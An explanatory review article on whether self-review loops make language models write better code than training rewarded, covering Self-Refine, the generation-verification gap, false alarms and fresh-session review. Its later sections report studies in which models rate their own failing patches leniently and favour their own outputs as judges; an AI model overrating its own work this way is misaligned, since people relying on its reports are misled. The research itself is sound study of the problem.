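# Whether self-review and critique loops improve language model outputs beyond what training rewarded

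## The review loop, the training reward and the question

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, one small piece at a time. A user or a script can give the output back to the same model, prompt it to find what is wrong, and then prompt it for a better version. Each examination of the output is a review pass. A review loop consists of drafting, review and revision, repeated until some rule ends the process. The loop is easy to set up because it needs only a few extra prompts. It is much less clear whether it improves the output in ways that the model's training never rewarded, which is the question here.

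Software is a good place to ask this question. Suppose someone wants a program that reads a file of orders, applies discounts, works out the tax and prints an invoice. The model writes one that passes every test, but it puts all the logic in a single function three hundred lines long. This does no harm until somebody wants a second kind of discount and has to read the whole function to find out what can safely change. The program lacks design quality, which is how well code is structured for reading, changing and extending, apart from whether it now works. If the same model reviews this program, will it flag the long function, and if so, will its rewrite be better or just different?

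### Where the abilities come from

A model gets its abilities in roughly two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Learning what programmers complain about helps the model predict how a discussion between them continues, so it picks up a good deal of judgement about code without anyone labelling code as good or bad. It also learns to imitate the large amount of bad code in those documents.

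The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for a task, a procedure gives each one a numerical score (the reward), and an update to the weights makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from people's preferences or from a second model that imitates them. In mathematics and coding, it often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the tests pass, and is then called a verifiable reward. The update uses only the score to judge an output, so it reinforces two invoice programs with the same score equally, even if their code is very different.

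A review loop runs after training, with the weights fixed. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) groups it with methods that use more computation to answer, without further training. Any improvement from the loop must therefore come from what is already in the weights or from outside the model.

### The loop, step by step

The best-known early form is Self-Refine, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built from one model and three prompts:

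1. Draft: the model gets the task and writes a first output.
2. Critique: the same model gets the task and the latest output, and writes feedback on it.
3. Stop or continue: the loop ends if the feedback contains a stop signal or the rounds have run out (the limit was four).
4. Revise: the model gets the task, the earlier outputs and all the feedback so far, and writes a new version. Then back to step 2.

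The prompts contained worked examples that steered the model toward feedback naming a particular spot and a particular change. For the invoice program, that would mean "move the tax calculation into its own function" rather than "improve the structure." On one task, making programs run faster, specific feedback helped only slightly more than vague feedback. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs on the first try, 26.0% after rounds of vague feedback and 27.5% after rounds of specific feedback, so vague feedback was enough for more than half of the small gain.

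A complete loop also needs a step, missing from the list, that compares the new version with the old one and accepts or rejects it. The basic algorithm returns the last revision, whether or not it improves on what came before. On tasks where quality went up and down between rounds, Madaan and colleagues kept the version the model had scored highest. For dialogue, they left the first draft out of that choice, so the loop could never return it, even if it was the best version.

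Later designs keep the same basic structure but change some of the steps. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate critique for some tasks and asks the model to revisit its answer. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critique with a restatement of the task, in which the model lists the variables and constraints before trying again.

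In the first results, Self-Refine added about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks and three OpenAI models. With GPT-4, the score for code readability rose from 27.4 to 56.2, but the mathematics score barely changed, from 92.9 to 93.1. The reason is that in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on a solution was that everything looked good. The loop seemed to help with style but to do almost nothing about hidden errors.

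These results are for models from 2023 and have not carried over well to newer ones. When Wan and colleagues ran a single round of Self-Refine on more recent models, average accuracy fell from 30 to 25% for GPT-4o-mini, from 73 to 70% for o3-mini and from 69 to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. It rose only for GPT-4o, from 34 to 36%. The test was hard, because they had picked puzzles and competition mathematics on which they expected older self-correction methods to fail, and it did not measure design quality.

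### Feedback from inside and from outside

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision in which the model relies only on its own abilities. External feedback is information from elsewhere, such as a test result, a measurement, a human comment or another model's opinion. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) studies a simple form of feedback from another model, in which a different model reviews the code once and never sees it run.

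Test results, the most common external signal, are useless for the invoice program because its tests already pass. A count of lines per function would be informative, as would a comment from the colleague who has to add the new discount.

Outside information can also enter a loop that looks intrinsic. In one version of their mathematics experiments, Madaan and colleagues used the answer key to decide which solutions needed revising, though the model still wrote the revisions. GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1% to 68.9% with the key and stayed at 64.1% without it.

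Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer the first time. This is puzzling for correctness, since training has already pushed the model toward correct answers. For design quality, a possible explanation is that nothing in training made the model's first draft reflect the quality it can recognise.

### What the reward covers

Suppose a program has three separate qualities: correctness, readability and extensibility. Suppose also that the reward depends only on correctness. Reward coverage is the set of qualities on which the reward depends. Here it contains only correctness, so readability and extensibility are uncovered.

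Separating the qualities like this is a simplification, but a fairly safe one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a single-author review of 628 studies that also reports new experiments, cites work on C# programs in which correctness and structural quality had a correlation of only 0.075. It also cites a study in which 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions had style or maintainability problems.

Training can change a quality that the reward doesn't cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's drafts use one long function and half use several short ones. The drafts with one long function pass the tests 60% of the time and the others 50%, because splitting up a program creates more places where the pieces can fail to fit together. If training keeps only the drafts that pass and teaches the model to imitate them, the share with one long function rises from 50% to about 55%. After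 ten such rounds with the same pass rates, it reaches about 86%, even though the reward never depended on length.

This follows a general rule. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each output by exp(βR), where R is the reward and β is how strongly training favors high-reward outputs, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. As β grows, the average of any other quality q changes at a rate equal to the covariance of q and R across the model's outputs. A quality the reward doesn't cover therefore rises if it tends to accompany high reward, falls if it tends to accompany low reward, and otherwise stays where pretraining left it. Real training is messier, so the rule is meant to show only the direction of the effect.

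The effect of a review pass on a quality that the training reward did not cover depends on the model's relation to that quality. There are three cases.

The model may have learned during pretraining to judge the quality. Complaints about overlong functions are common in code reviews and style guides, so a model that wrote a three-hundred-line function may well be able to identify it as too long when asked. A review pass can then use that judgement to improve the function. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the improvement available when a model judges its own outputs.

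The model may also never have learned to judge the quality under review. For example, whether the invoice program should make room for new discounts or for new currencies depends on what the business plans to do, which the model can't learn from general text. It has read thousands of paragraphs about extensibility and can write a confident one, but that paragraph will contain no information about this program's future. Another round of review won't add any unless someone supplies the plans.

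The remaining case, where training has pushed against the quality, is the hardest to predict. The invented example with the long functions is one such case. Training may have changed only the habit of writing long functions and left the judgement intact. The review can then catch the fault, although the revision comes from the same weights and may repeat the habit. If training has also shifted the judgement, the reviewer, which uses those weights too, will approve the long function or even ask for a longer one. The evidence for such pressure is indirect. Kadam points to Singhal and colleagues, who traced much of the reward gained in training on human preferences to longer responses, and to Liu and colleagues, who found that a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO has a bias toward longer outputs, especially wrong ones. Neither team studied code quality, so a push toward bloated code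 is plausible but so far unproven.

All three cases can apply to one program. The model might detect the poor variable names, lack information about the coming currencies and have been trained to favour the long function. This is a reason to distrust any single answer to whether self-review "works".

### What a fair test needs

Most problems with the early evidence come from comparisons that favoured the loop. The clearest example is a Self-Refine task in which the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The loop raised the share of words used from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt didn't clearly require all the words, while the feedback prompt had the model check which were missing. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, a single call reached 81.8%. Adding the loop lowered the share to 75.1%.

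So the first prompt must contain the same instructions as the review prompt. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state a broader condition in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, that a claim of self-correction has to start from the best first response the model could have given with the same resources. If the review prompt for the invoice program includes an instruction to keep functions short, the first prompt must include it too. Otherwise the experiment measures the effect of adding the instruction. This condition may remove less of the loop's benefit for design than it did for word lists. In Kadam's experiments, asking for quality in a single call left the complexity of the code almost unchanged and increased the number of issues reported by a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it), so a loop might still improve the code after a fair first prompt.

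The comparison must also use equal compute. A loop of three rounds takes seven calls to the model, one for the draft and two for each round, and the prompts get longer as the history grows. The same compute could produce several independent drafts. Madaan and colleagues compared the refined output with four separate drafts from ChatGPT, and people preferred the refined output to all four. The test was strict in requiring the refined output to beat every draft, but lenient in that four drafts take less compute than seven calls. In mathematics, Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote over nine answers scored 88.2%, while a debate between copies of the model, also using nine responses, scored 83.0%.

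Programs are hard to combine by majority vote, so sampling needs another way to choose among drafts. Kadam used a ranking that relied on a static analyser. With budgets of four, eight or sixteen calls, this matched or beat self-refinement in most comparisons, on measures that the ranking did not optimise. This is the best evidence so far that much of the apparent benefit of reviewing comes from making more model calls. It does not fully isolate the model's own judgement, though, because the analyser gave the sampling side a measuring tool that a plain self-review loop lacks.

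Finally, the measure of quality has to be independent of the reviewer. If the reviewer dislikes long functions and the score counts functions, the loop can raise the score just by splitting the invoice program into forty fragments. Something like this may have happened in Self-Refine's readability experiment, which counted functions, reasonably enough, because long ones are hard to follow. The model's rewrites averaged 1.33 to 1.41 functions, depending on the setting, against 0.70 for rewrites by human annotators. The count is probably a poor measure of structure, since otherwise the model would be about twice as good as people at structuring code. Kadam also treats correctness as a control on every other measure, since a tidier program that no longer works is no improvement.

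A fair test on the invoice program would compare two methods, each given the same request for code that is correct and easy to extend. In the first, the model writes a draft and puts it through three rounds of self-review. In the second, the same model writes six drafts and uses a seventh call to pick one. A programmer who does not know which method produced which version then adds the second kind of discount to each, and the experimenter records how long it takes and what breaks. Hardly anyone has run such a test. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality beyond the one their technique was meant to improve. Stav and colleagues tested newer models but left out both code synthesis and comparisons with repeated sampling.

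## Why a review pass could add quality the first draft lacked

Without external feedback, a review pass can draw only on what is already in the model's weights. The usual explanation for how it could still improve a draft is that judging can be easier than producing. A person who needs an hour to solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute by looking for repeated digits. If something similar holds for a language model, it can use its judgement to improve on its first attempt.

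The invoice program makes it plausible that a review pass could improve design. The model writes code from top to bottom, so when it starts the main function, the function's length is still undetermined. During the review, all three hundred lines are in the prompt. An experiment would have to test whether the model can use them, and it would need a measurable outcome.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a number, the generation-verification gap. They start with J(f), the average quality of the outputs of a model f. The model then scores each of its own outputs, and the scores become weights w. An output with a high weight counts for more in the average, and an output with a weight of zero drops out. The average quality after this reweighting is J(f[w]), and the gap is the difference:

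gap(f) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

Suppose the model writes four different drafts of the invoice program, all equally often, and only one has a good structure. If that draft counts as 1 and the others as 0, the average quality is 0.25. Now the same model judges whether each draft is well structured, and is right 80% of the time for good and bad drafts alike. Out of 100 outputs, 25 are good, and the model accepts 20 of them, along with 15 of the 75 bad ones. Of the 35 accepted outputs, 20 are good, or 57%, so average quality rises from 0.25 to 0.57, a gap of 0.32.

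With a judge that is right 90% of the time, the share of good drafts rises from 25% to 75%. With one that is right half the time, the share stays at 25%. If training has biased the model toward long functions, so that its judgments are right only 30% of the time, the share falls to 12.5% and the gap is negative.

For a single task, the average quality after reweighting is E[wq]/E[w], where q is an output's quality, w is the weight the judge gives it, and E is the average over the model's outputs. The change from the original average, E[q], is the covariance of w and q divided by E[w]. Training changes a quality that the reward doesn't cover by a similar rule, with the reward in place of the judge's weights. Self-review therefore improves structure only if the model tends to give better-structured outputs more approval, which may be true even where those outputs are no more likely to pass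 tests.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also compute a relative gap. For each task, they divide the gain by the room left for improvement. In the example, that is 0.32/0.75, or about 0.43.

The gap measures how much judgement improves quality when it is used only to select among finished drafts. A review loop normally rewrites the draft, so it can improve quality by more than the gap if it produces a fifth draft better than the other four, or do worse if it damages a good one.

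### Which models and tasks had a gap

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Base models have been through pretraining but no later training, so any judgement these models had came from pretraining. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer by several methods. In one, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model reasoned in writing before giving a verdict or a mark out of ten. In the last, it compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

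In mathematics, medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging. For the three larger Qwen-2 models, keeping only answers that passed three separate checks raised accuracy by 3.65 to 7.61 percentage points. The smallest models could solve some of the problems, but they had no gap or a negative one with nearly every way of judging.

On trivia questions, filtering changed the accuracy of every Qwen-2 model by less than one percentage point, although the largest model answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, because producing a fact and recognising it depend on the same knowledge.

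The sudoku result was more surprising. Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights had gaps of about zero on small four-by-four puzzles, even though checking a sudoku takes far less work than solving one. The model with 72 billion weights solved 8.8% of the puzzles unaided, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that pretraining gave most models plenty of examples of mathematical checking but few of sudoku checking, so a model has to work out how to check a sudoku, and only the largest could. If they are right, even an easy check helps only if the model has learned to carry it out. Design quality may be closer to mathematics than to sudoku, since complaints about code structure are common in pretraining text, but the study did not measure it.

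The relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, at least when the models reasoned and scored answers out of ten. The plain gap showed no such trend. Another experiment, where one model judged another's answers, helps explain why. The gap widened as the judge became more capable and narrowed as the writer did, because a better writer's errors are harder to detect. In self-review, the judge and the writer improve together, so a stronger model will not necessarily gain more from reviewing its own code.

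Song and colleagues also repeated the process over several rounds, each time training the model on the answers it had approved. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of all sizes. The models became more likely to get a question right within a few attempts but less likely to get it right within many, which suggests that they were losing rare correct answers that they couldn't recognise. Each round changed the model's weights, which a review loop doesn't do, so the figure of two or three rounds doesn't carry over directly to review passes.

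### Where the improvement comes from

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of such gains in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction".) They accept that a model cannot create information by working on its own outputs, but argue that it can reach knowledge that ordinary generation fails to bring out. They call this sharpening, which means shifting probability toward the outputs that the model itself scores highest.

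Their theory scores an output by the probability the model gives to the whole of it. A model can miss its most probable output because it writes one piece at a time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has a 60% chance of opening the invoice program with one big function, which it then continues in one of ten equally likely ways. It has a 40% chance of opening with a small helper function, which it always continues in the same way. Each program with the big function then has a probability of 6%, and the program with the helper function has a probability of 40%. A model that always takes the most likely next step will open with the big function and write one of the 6% programs. Comparing finished programs of both kinds would show that the one with the helper function scores higher. Finding the most probable output is intractable in the worst case, but computing the probability of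 a given output is easy.

The theory also shows that selection can only find outputs the model sometimes writes. Huang, Block and colleagues measure how rare the top-scoring output is with a coverage coefficient, which is 1 divided by that output's probability, averaged over tasks. (This coverage is unrelated to reward coverage.) In the example, the coefficient is 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the model wrote the helper-function program once in a thousand attempts, the coefficient would be 1,000. They prove that, for methods that sample outputs and look up their probabilities, the worst-case number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient.

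In the experiments, seven models answered questions from six sets covering mathematics, logic and science. Taking the most probable of up to 50 sampled answers beat taking a single random sample for every model and every set. It beat greedy decoding, a stronger baseline that picks the most likely token at each step, for only some combinations of model and task. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 samples.

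Drawing more samples sometimes made results worse. In one case, a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. In another, the method favoured short answers, which tend to have higher total probabilities, and so discarded useful reasoning. A lack of good answers was rarely the problem, because at least one of the 50 samples was almost always correct. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, however, 50 guesses would usually include the right answer anyway.

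None of these experiments involved prompting the model for a judgement, though Huang, Block and colleagues note that doing so would fit the same framework. The difference matters for design quality because a program's probability reflects how typical it is. A lot of typical code has overlong functions, so sharpening by probability could make structure worse. Asking the model specifically about structure might improve it, but that is a guess the theory doesn't settle.

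### How the gap appears and disappears in training

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied when a model's ability to produce an answer differs from its ability to judge one. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, so that they could control how often each fact appeared in training. They trained eight models on ten paraphrases of every fact. Throughout training, they tested each model on both producing the answer ("What is the cure?") and judging a proposed one ("Is this the cure?").

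Every model learned to judge answers before it learned to produce them. For a while, a model could tell right answers from wrong ones at well above chance but almost never gave the right answer itself. This gap usually closed with more training. The training loss, the usual measure of how well a model is learning, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

Next, Davidson and colleagues trained the models further on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off much higher. This gives some support to the idea that training on test results changes the code a model writes but leaves its judgement of code mostly intact. The parallel is loose, however, because these models learned from sentences rather than from a reward, and each invented fact had one right answer, whereas a program can be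 structured well in many ways.

Another of their experiments is less encouraging. When the researchers changed the answer in the training sentences, the models switched to producing the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A reviewer with that defect would approve both the three-hundred-line function and the version split into parts. Because it could not choose between them, its gap would be zero, however much it appeared to know about good structure.

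The researchers also tested commercial models on real facts. GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model released in 2026, was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown possible scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, which the researchers had made by shifting real scores by up to ten points. By the formula for the gap, filtering would raise accuracy from 50% to 87% if the model's own mistakes were as easy to reject as the altered scores. The near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found on trivia suggests that they often aren't.

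Davidson and colleagues instead suggest that the result was near zero because the models had met the facts often enough for their ability to produce answers to catch up with their ability to judge them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the models getting most of the questions wrong, unless they had met the facts behind those questions too rarely even to recognise them. Davidson and colleagues did not test selection among a model's own answers, which would help to decide between the explanations.

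They also distinguish the gap for facts from a computational gap, as with sudoku, where checking a solution takes less work than finding one, and an aesthetic gap, as when someone recognises great prose but can't write it. Design quality seems to involve both computation and taste. Counting the lines in a function is a computation, but deciding whether the tax calculation belongs with the discounts is closer to taste. Almost all the measurements so far concern facts and computation, because right answers are available for those.

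### When generation outruns judgement

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues for the opposite view, that models can produce things they don't understand, because training teaches them to imitate expert output directly, which doesn't require the understanding a human expert would need first. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, but when asked about it, answered that the friends had sketched only one.

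The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, comparing how well models and people could write an answer with how well they could pick the right one from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one model beat people at writing and lost to them at picking. This sounds like a negative gap, but the comparison is with people. Suppose a model writes good answers 90% of the time and picks correctly 92% of the time, while people manage 85% and 97%. That would support the paradox, even though the model is better at picking than at writing. (The numbers are invented.)

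Another of their results is more worrying for self-review. GPT-4 scored 100% at picking the right summary of an article when the wrong ones were obviously wrong, but 19% when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy fell much less. Two versions of the invoice program that both pass the tests are likely to differ in subtle ways, so choosing between them seems closer to the harder summary task.

Later work has found direct contradictions between what models write and how they judge it. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives a case in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then marked the same answer wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this more systematically. The researchers asked models for an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked in a separate query whether the example fitted. Every model contradicted itself,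 with incoherence scores from 0.02 to 0.64. All the scores were better than chance, but the worst were bad enough to make self-review doubtful. The same test would be easy to run on a coding concept such as "a function with a single responsibility".

The evidence from difficult mathematics is more favourable. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models each judged the steps of their own solutions, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. The models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, so these models must have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

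*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) helps explain why the findings vary. Models gained more from checking on logical and mathematical tasks than on factual ones, as Song and colleagues had found. They gained less from checking their own work, or that of models from the same family, than from checking an unrelated model's work. They tended to accept wrong solutions that resembled their own reasoning. Training for reasoning made the gain from self-checking smaller still, so results for base models may not apply to current coding models, which have had a great deal of such training.

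### What better design would require

If the reward covers only test results, the judgement about code structure that a review pass needs must come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining. The results for base models show that pretraining can produce useful judgement in mathematics, but the sudoku results suggest that it may not do so where examples of checking are rare. Pretraining may also produce useful judgement about code structure, and that judgement may survive later training on test results. Both claims are inferences, and the findings of *When Does Verification Pay Off?* are some evidence against the second.

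The model must also be able to write the better program. If one draft in four is well structured, a set of four drafts has a 68% chance of containing at least one good one. If only one in a hundred is, the chance falls to 4%, and even a perfect judge will usually have no good draft to choose. Revision could loosen this limit because the critique changes the prompt. With a suggestion to move the tax calculation into its own function, the model may become likely to produce a structure it almost never produces unasked. This is probably the best reason to expect more from a review loop than from picking among drafts. But neither Song and colleagues nor Huang, Block and colleagues tested rewriting, so their results don't show that it has this effect.

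Finally, the prompt has to get the model to use its judgement. Song and colleagues found that different ways of asking for a verdict on the same answers produced only weakly correlated results, so a model may catch a fault under one prompt and miss it under another. There are also signs of unused judgement in coding, where agents admit omissions when asked and some prompts improve code structure. But a fair first prompt would contain the same instructions as the review prompt, so the review itself adds quality only if seeing the finished draft lets the model follow an instruction it could not follow while writing.

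## What a model misses when it reviews its own work

A review loop can improve the invoice program only if the review pass finds a real fault in it. The reviewer can err by approving a faulty program (a miss) or by objecting to a sound one (a false alarm). The rates of these two errors mean little on their own, because a reviewer could avoid every miss by objecting to everything, or every false alarm by approving everything.

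A model can miss a fault in its own work for at least four reasons. It may not know enough to recognise the fault. It may have learned something false, which misleads it both when it writes and when it reviews. It may be able to recognise the fault but judge its own text too leniently. Or it may read the author's description of the work along with the code and be persuaded that nothing is wrong. Each reason calls for a different remedy. Opening a new session with the same model might reduce the leniency, and also the persuasion if the new session doesn't include the description, but it can't add knowledge or correct a false belief.

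### False alarms

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured both misses and false alarms. They took more than 700 small programming tasks from three public benchmarks and, for each task, paired a correct program with a buggy one. Five models read a task and one of its programs, then judged, without running the program, whether it met the requirement. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no, a longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest added a request for a corrected program.

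The longer prompts made GPT-4o much more likely to reject correct code. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, it rejected 26.2% of correct programs with the shortest prompt and 73.2% with the longest. On another benchmark, MBPP, the rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. GPT-4o rarely missed bugs even with the shortest prompt, accepting four buggy HumanEval programs, and it accepted none with the longest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less, rejecting 26.2% of correct HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt and 36.0% with the longest. Asking Mistral Small for an explanation instead made it reject fewer correct HumanEval programs and accept more buggy ones.

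The longest prompt resembles a review loop that asks for a critique and then a revision. Suppose 90 of 100 drafts are correct. At its HumanEval rates, GPT-4o with the longest prompt would reject all 10 wrong drafts and about 66 of the correct ones, so 87% of its rejections would be false alarms. With the shortest prompt, 71% would still be false alarms.

In nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code, the reviewing model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that didn't exist. Complaints about readability or speed were rare, but the models were asked only whether the code met the requirement, so the result doesn't show how often models invent design faults. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation named the right kind of bug in only 58 to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark,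 so a revision based on that explanation may repair the wrong thing.

Jin and Chen reduced the false alarms by running the original program and the model's proposed fix on the same tests. If both passed and behaved the same, they overruled the objection. The average false alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, although part of that fall was guaranteed because the correct programs pass the benchmark's tests by construction. The rule would also reject useful suggestions about design, such as splitting up the three-hundred-line function, because such changes should leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

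The models in this experiment are no longer the newest, and they judged programs from a benchmark rather than their own, so their false alarm rates don't show how a model treats its own work. A model might be more lenient with its own work and raise fewer false alarms.

### Missing knowledge and false beliefs

Suppose the law requires the invoice program to round the tax once, on the total. A model that hasn't learned this rule has nothing to check the program against, so its verdict is a guess. If a model has instead learned to round the tax on every line, it will write that error into the program and then approve it in review.

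If each review misses a fault 40% of the time and the misses are independent, three reviews all miss it only 6.4% of the time, though each review also adds its own false alarms. But if the misses all come from one false belief, three reviews miss the fault as often as one does. Such shared errors are likely when the same model is both author and reviewer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reported that models tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own reasoning, which fits this explanation.

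More evidence comes from research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that earlier studies had mistaken judges' ignorance for self-preference. A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a better answer, whoever wrote the worse one. The researchers had a judge compare its own inferior answer with a better one from another model, then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly inferior one from a third model. They counted it as self-preference only if the judge favoured its own answer more than the replacement.

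With this correction, only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant. On reading questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer a 33.5% chance of being the better one, and gave other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 percentage points higher. It was therefore struggling with the questions rather than favouring its own answers. On open-ended instructions, Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own inferior answers over other models' by 22.9 points. Some self-preference is therefore real, but much of what looks like it is an inability to judge the answers. The method can't distinguish missing knowledge from a false belief that several models share, since either would make a judge accept another model's mistake.

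### Leniency towards the model's own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) held knowledge constant by placing the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. If a model corrects the error only in the user's message, a lack of knowledge can't explain why it left the error in its own reply. The errors ranged from the claim that one plus one is three to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

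Tsui calls the shortfall the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means the model recovers from its own errors as often as from the user's, and a blind spot of 100% means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when it was its own, which gives a blind spot of 57%. Its average blind spot over the three sets of questions was 41.4%. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

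These figures probably overstate the problem for a review loop, because the models were continuing their own replies after an error, and nobody had asked them to review anything. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. A prompt to look for faults is a stronger hint, so it may also remove most of the blind spot.

Reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of thought before answering, had a small or even negative blind spot. Tsui traces the difference to training data. In several common datasets for non-reasoning models, the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while examples from reasoning models often contain dozens.

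The main experiment used planted errors, and the results for natural errors are much less encouraging. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented each one to the model that made it as if it were the user's. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases. This is a lower bound on the share of mistakes the models had the knowledge to catch, since a model can fail for other reasons even when the error appears to be someone else's. Missing knowledge and false beliefs probably explain most of the remaining failures, although larger models may differ.

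Models can also be lenient when they are asked to judge their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, from 0 to 10. The models rated patches either in the conversation where they had written them or in a new conversation, where the patch appeared in the user's message. In a new conversation, a patch that passed the tests had a 99% chance of being rated higher than one that failed. That chance fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Compared with ratings in a new conversation, ratings in the original conversation were higher mostly for the patches that failed.

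The 99% figure shows that the failing patches in this experiment were easy to recognise, so lack of knowledge hardly mattered. The study did not measure how leniency affects subtler judgements, such as comparing two versions of the invoice program that both pass the tests.

Khullar and colleagues also found that a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the leniency. This seems to conflict with the small blind spots of reasoning models, but Tsui tested whether a model would correct a mistake and continue, while Khullar and colleagues tested how it rated a finished patch. Training on long reasoning could make a model quick to retract a wrong step without making it stricter about completed work.

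It is less clear what makes a model treat text as its own. In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, telling the models that they had written a patch had little effect, and the patch's position in the conversation mattered more. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels did affect scores. Their judges scored selections instead of written text, so they couldn't use writing style as a clue. The judges showed no preference for their own selections when there were no labels, but they gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own and lower scores to anything labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

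Hiding the author's name may do little to reduce a model's bias toward its own work when the text itself is recognisable. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

The evidence closest to code comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in which model judges checked outputs against a rubric, a written list of criteria. On a coding benchmark, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, was 1.88 for outputs the judge recognised as its own. This may be partly because judges favour text they find predictable, which their own text tends to be. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ratio was still 1.48 when the comparison included only the outputs most predictable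 to the judge.

Self-preference may distort a review loop less than it distorts a comparison between different models. If a model wrote both the draft and the revision and overrates them by the same amount, it still ranks the better one higher. The bias does more harm when the model decides whether to keep revising, because a model that overrates everything it wrote may approve the first draft.

### Moving the review to a fresh session

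If the old conversation makes the reviewer lenient, the natural remedy is to review the work without it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. (This is not the Song of *Mind the Gap*.) The test used 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. The model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

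| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

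Precision is the share of the reviewer's complaints that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that it found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

Review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session. In the first run, the effect size for F1 was 0.72, meaning the average advantage was 0.72 times the standard deviation of the differences across pieces. The result was still significant over all three runs (p = 0.004, corrected for multiple comparisons).

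Reviewing in a fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than one ordinary review in the same session, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of Song's paper reported a significant advantage, with an effect size of 0.52, based on the first run alone. In the second version, Song dropped one run of the ordinary review because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they might not have been real model output. With that run included, the advantage would have been significant. The result therefore supports using a fresh session for a second review, but not the claim that a fresh session beats a single self-review.

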